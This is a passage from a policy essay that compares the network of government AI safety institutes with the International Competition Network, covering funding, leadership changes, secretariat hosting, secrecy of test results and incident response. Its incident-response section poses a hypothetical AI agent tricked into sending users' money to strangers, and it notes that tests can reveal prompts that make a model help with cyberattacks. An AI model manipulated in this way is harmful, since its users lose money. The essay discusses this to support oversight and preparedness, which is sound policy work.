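| Singapore | Media and communications authority | S$50 million set-up grant from 2022 |
| Japan | Information technology agency | Unclear |
| France | A computer science institute and a measurement laboratory | Unclear |

Only the UK and Canada had funding commitments lasting several years, the closest equivalent among the institutes to a competition authority's regular budget. These figures are two years old, and a future government could withdraw money promised until 2030.

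The United States has had neither a statute nor a long-term promise. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would put the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, no more than it had provided two years earlier.

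The centre's leadership changed faster than its budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the centre had its third name since the network's launch, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the House bill would give it a fourth.

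That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials described an informal arrangement under which the centre's officials would report to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Some critics feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

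According to the same story, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. The halt in publishing may hurt the network more than the change in reporting lines. A member that publishes nothing can still send people to meetings, but the other institutes learn less from it, and the network's July guidance relies heavily on a NIST draft.

Competition authorities have political troubles too, but the ICN has more than 140 members, so trouble at one barely affects the network. The AI institutes' network has only ten members, and the United States convened its first meeting and was its first chair.

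### Members to share the work

In spring 2026 the ICN listed 34 posts for agencies, counting the Secretariat team, the working group chairs and the smaller administrative teams. If ten AI institutes divided the same number of posts, each would have three or four.

The AI institutes' network needs far fewer members to do its work than the ICN does. Its ten members can all speak on one call, it has no new members to admit, and with only one or two projects it doesn't need five standing groups. Thirteen agencies did most of the discussion that produced the ICN's merger practices, so ten institutes should be able to manage one project of that kind at a time. They did slightly more than that in July 2026, when the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on a question that members had left open while the network finished its guidance.

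However, some of the ten members had no institute at the launch, and the same few have repeatedly done the larger testing jobs. If Singapore or the UK dropped out of a joint test, the network would have trouble finding a replacement.

There is also no large pool of institutes waiting to join. More than 130 jurisdictions have a competition law, but Araujo and colleagues counted only seven with an AI safety institute or a similar body in October 2024. They mentioned a Chinese "AI Safety Network" of research organisations but found little sign of government involvement in it. They thought a second wave of institutes might follow, more interested in innovation and the benefits of AI, and that this model might appeal more to developing countries.

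Such members could help considerably with tests in more languages, but they would also have other priorities. An institute that wants to know whether a model gives farmers sound advice may have little interest in a document on testing models for dangerous abilities. The ICN faced a similar problem when newer agencies wanted simpler rules on dominant firms, and it often responded with vaguer text.

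### A host that will stay

Canada's Competition Bureau did the ICN's secretarial work for most of two decades. The UK has been Network Coordinator for one year.

The UK is the obvious member to do it. The American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations predicted, roughly correctly, that the British institute would probably remain the leader and that the American one might play a smaller international role if its funding stayed weak.

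The British institute has also survived one change of government. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created and strongly supported it, lost the July 2024 election, and the next government kept the institute and renamed it. One election is limited evidence, but most of the other institutes have less.

It is much less clear who would take over from the UK. When the ICN's Secretariat moved to Italy, six other agencies, including the old host, helped to run it. A team of seven would include most of the members of the AI institutes' network.

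The EU's AI Office has the firmest legal basis, but it also has to enforce the law against the companies that make the models. The Centre for Future Generations warned that this could make it harder to win those companies' trust, and doubted that the office was well designed for an institute's work. The office still had no head for its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch, though that was in 2024 and is weak evidence of its capacity now. Singapore has experience from helping to lead all three joint tests. Canada had funding promised until 2029. It also has a long record of doing this job for the competition authorities, but in a different part of its government.

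Any of them could probably organise calls and keep a website. Replacing the British institute's drafting and testing would be much harder.

### How long the advice lasts

Members did not amend several of the ICN's early merger practices until 2017 and 2018, about fifteen years after adopting them. The cartel manual's chapter on raids went sixteen years without an update. That was too long, but a new investigator could still have learned from the old version how to plan a search.

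Some of the AI institutes' advice should last just as well. Evaluators will still need to decide what they are testing for before they start, and scores will still need a margin of error. The more detailed advice depends on how current models work, which tests are still hard enough to be useful, and what tools evaluators have. In February 2026 UK AISI acknowledged that there was not yet scientific agreement on good practice for testing complete AI systems. Five months later, the first guidance left out agents, and members made them the next subject.

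The sooner guidance goes out of date, the more work members have to do to maintain it. Suppose a network has ten guidance documents. If each stays sound for ten years, members have to revise about one a year, and an agency interested in the subject will usually volunteer. If each lasts only a year, members have to revise all ten every year. One team revising them one at a time, at five months each, would never catch up.

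The network could avoid some of this by separating lasting principles from details, as the ICN does with its short practices and longer comments. Somebody would still have to notice when the details were out of date. The ICN has often been slow to notice, which has done limited harm because merger law changes slowly, but the AI institutes can't count on such slow change in their own field.

### Keeping secrets out of the network

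ICN members handle specific cases outside the network, so its Secretariat never has to store their confidential files.

AI institutes also hold a lot of confidential material. They may test a model before its release, learn how a company's safeguards work, or find instructions that make a model help with a cyberattack. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network. For each kind of useful information, an institute would consider whether sharing it might expose a company's secrets, and whether a leak might help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones. If both risks are low, the institute would share the information by default. If either is high, it would keep the information out of the network, though it might still give it to a trusted ally.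 It would decide unclear cases one by one.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep out of the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for evaluation and for managing risk | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
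| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Model weights and other company secrets |

Nearly everything the AI institutes' network has published belongs in the left-hand column or among the safer items in the middle column. If members keep to such material, this condition holds, because they, like the ICN, don't need a central store of secrets.

This condition holds only while the network's ambitions stay modest, and AI institutes have a further reason for caution that competition authorities mostly lack. Competition authorities have the legal power to raid offices and demand documents, while most AI institutes depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. Thurnherr points out that a company may share less next time if it finds that its secrets have spread to ten governments.

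The framework is one researcher's tentative proposal, and it rates many of the risks and benefits as unclear. It also puts detailed testing methods in the middle column, which is awkward for a network whose purpose is to improve testing. A method for finding out whether a model can help with a dangerous task is partly a method for getting it to help. The Canadian institute faced the same difficulty in its paper on what evaluators should disclose. Members can agree in public on how to report a cybersecurity test, but some members will have to compare the test questions in private.

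### Outside experts who draft

Private lawyers with experience of cross-border deals wrote the first drafts of the ICN's merger practices.

The AI institutes have drawn on outsiders less directly. Companies and researchers joined the discussions in San Diego, and industry and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, according to UK AISI. NIST (2026) had released its draft on automated evaluations for public comment, so outsiders could also influence the text that the network used as the basis for its guidance.

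The institutes may need less help of this kind. Competition officials in 2002 had never filed a merger, but the larger AI institutes run evaluations themselves and have hired people who used to run them for AI companies. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the British institute reported within its first three months that its recruits had more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories.

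If the network wants volunteers, the best-informed ones will often work for the companies whose models the institutes test. The ICN's lawyers also had an interest, since their clients wanted fewer filings, but they worked for many companies, some of which might later be customers of a merging firm. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and each has a direct interest in which tests count. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that critics already worried about the institutes' closeness to industry. Independent testing organisations and universities would be safer choices to write a first draft, though many of them also rely on the companies for access to models.

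### Jobs the ICN has never had

The ICN writes guidance and holds meetings. Its 25 years of operation are therefore very little evidence of how a network without its own staff would handle work that must be done on a fixed date, under tight security or urgently outside office hours.

The AI institutes ran three joint tests in nine months by asking one or more members to lead each one. That arrangement suits occasional experiments. If members wanted results within three weeks of every major model release, they would need test questions that no developer had seen, software that worked on the new model, computing time, reviewers for each language, and an agreement with the company about access. Officials who fit the network around another job can't keep all this ready between releases, so a regular programme would need a few permanent engineers and a coordinator.

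The engineers and reviewers wouldn't have to work for a central office. The British institute already maintains Inspect, a testing platform that other institutes can use, so it could employ the engineers, and another member could manage the reviewers. The network would then depend even more on the UK, but hiring this way would be much simpler than setting up a new international body.

The need to store sensitive results is a stronger argument for a separate office. Somebody has to decide who may see each file, record who has seen it, and answer to the company if it leaks. The people doing this need security clearance and should not change every two years. If one member held everything, the others would have to trust that government's courts, ministers and intelligence services with it. Members might prefer an office with its own legal status, but that would require the money and negotiations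 that both networks have avoided. They could also keep each result only at the institute that produced it, which is closer to what Thurnherr recommends.

Responding to an incident is the most demanding of these jobs. Suppose the Singapore institute discovers on a Friday evening that a widely used AI agent can be tricked into sending its users' money to strangers. The institute has to tell the developer, and it probably wants to warn the other institutes before criminals find the trick. But it may not know whom to call in Ottawa or Nairobi, whether the person who answers is allowed to receive confidential information, or who decides when to warn the public.

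*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that governments and companies have put most of their effort into preventing such failures and too little into agreeing what to do afterwards. Other fields assign response duties in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

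The paper proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios. Each organisation would state what would trigger its plan, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. Mengesha also warns that warning systems decay into periodic check-ins without continuous funding. The ICN's neglected website and ageing documents are a mild version of that problem. The paper does not discuss the AI institutes' network, and nobody has tried the registry, so the paper is better evidence of the need for preparation than of any particular solution.

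An emergency contact available at all hours would need permanent staff. Covering one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and five or six allowing for holidays and sick leave. The institutes could make this cheaper by dividing the day among Asia, Europe and North America, with each region covering its own working hours and a few people on call at weekends. They would still need named people with authority to act, a secure channel that they test regularly, and someone responsible for keeping the list of contact numbers current.

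### The problem of studying a survivor

People who want to run a network without its own office tend to study the ICN because it has survived, so they may overlook similar networks that failed. Suppose that twenty networks start without an office and five survive, while another twenty start with one and fifteen survive. Someone who studied only the five survivors without an office could write an encouraging report and never learn that three-quarters of such networks had failed. Nobody seems to have counted the actual survival rates, partly because an informal network can fail without formally closing.

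A few other regulators' networks give a slightly wider view.

| Network | Founded | Who did the secretariat's work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network | 1992 | A member, now for about three years at a time | Grew from 20 countries to about 60 |
| Global Harmonization Task Force (medical devices) | 1992 | Founding members in turn | Closed in 2012 |
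| International Medical Device Regulators Forum | 2011 | The regulator in the chair, which changed every year | Replaced the task force |
| International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators | 2006 | No permanent office at first | Opened one in Tokyo in 2017 |
| Global Privacy Assembly, formerly the ICDPPC | 1979 | In 2018, the authority in the chair | Debated a permanent office that year |

The consumer protection network, on which the ICN's founders modelled their own, has grown for more than thirty years with a rotating secretariat. The privacy conference lasted nearly four decades before its members seriously discussed a permanent office, although its website and files suffered from the handovers. The Dutch environment ministry and the US Environmental Protection Agency founded a network for environmental enforcement officials in 1989, and the president of a non-profit institute later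 directed its secretariat. A university or non-profit could likewise run a secretariat for AI institutes, at least for work that involves no secrets.

The audit regulators are the most useful precedent for delaying the decision on a permanent secretariat. They worked together for about ten years before opening their office, and by then they knew one another and had a settled programme. The AI institutes could also wait, but they have less time if they want to run regular tests or prepare for emergencies.

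The medical device task force was the only one of the five to close, and its rotating secretariat was probably not the main cause. Industry had been a full partner in it, and regulators wanted a forum they controlled. They gave the new forum a rotating secretariat too, and kept using many of the task force's documents.
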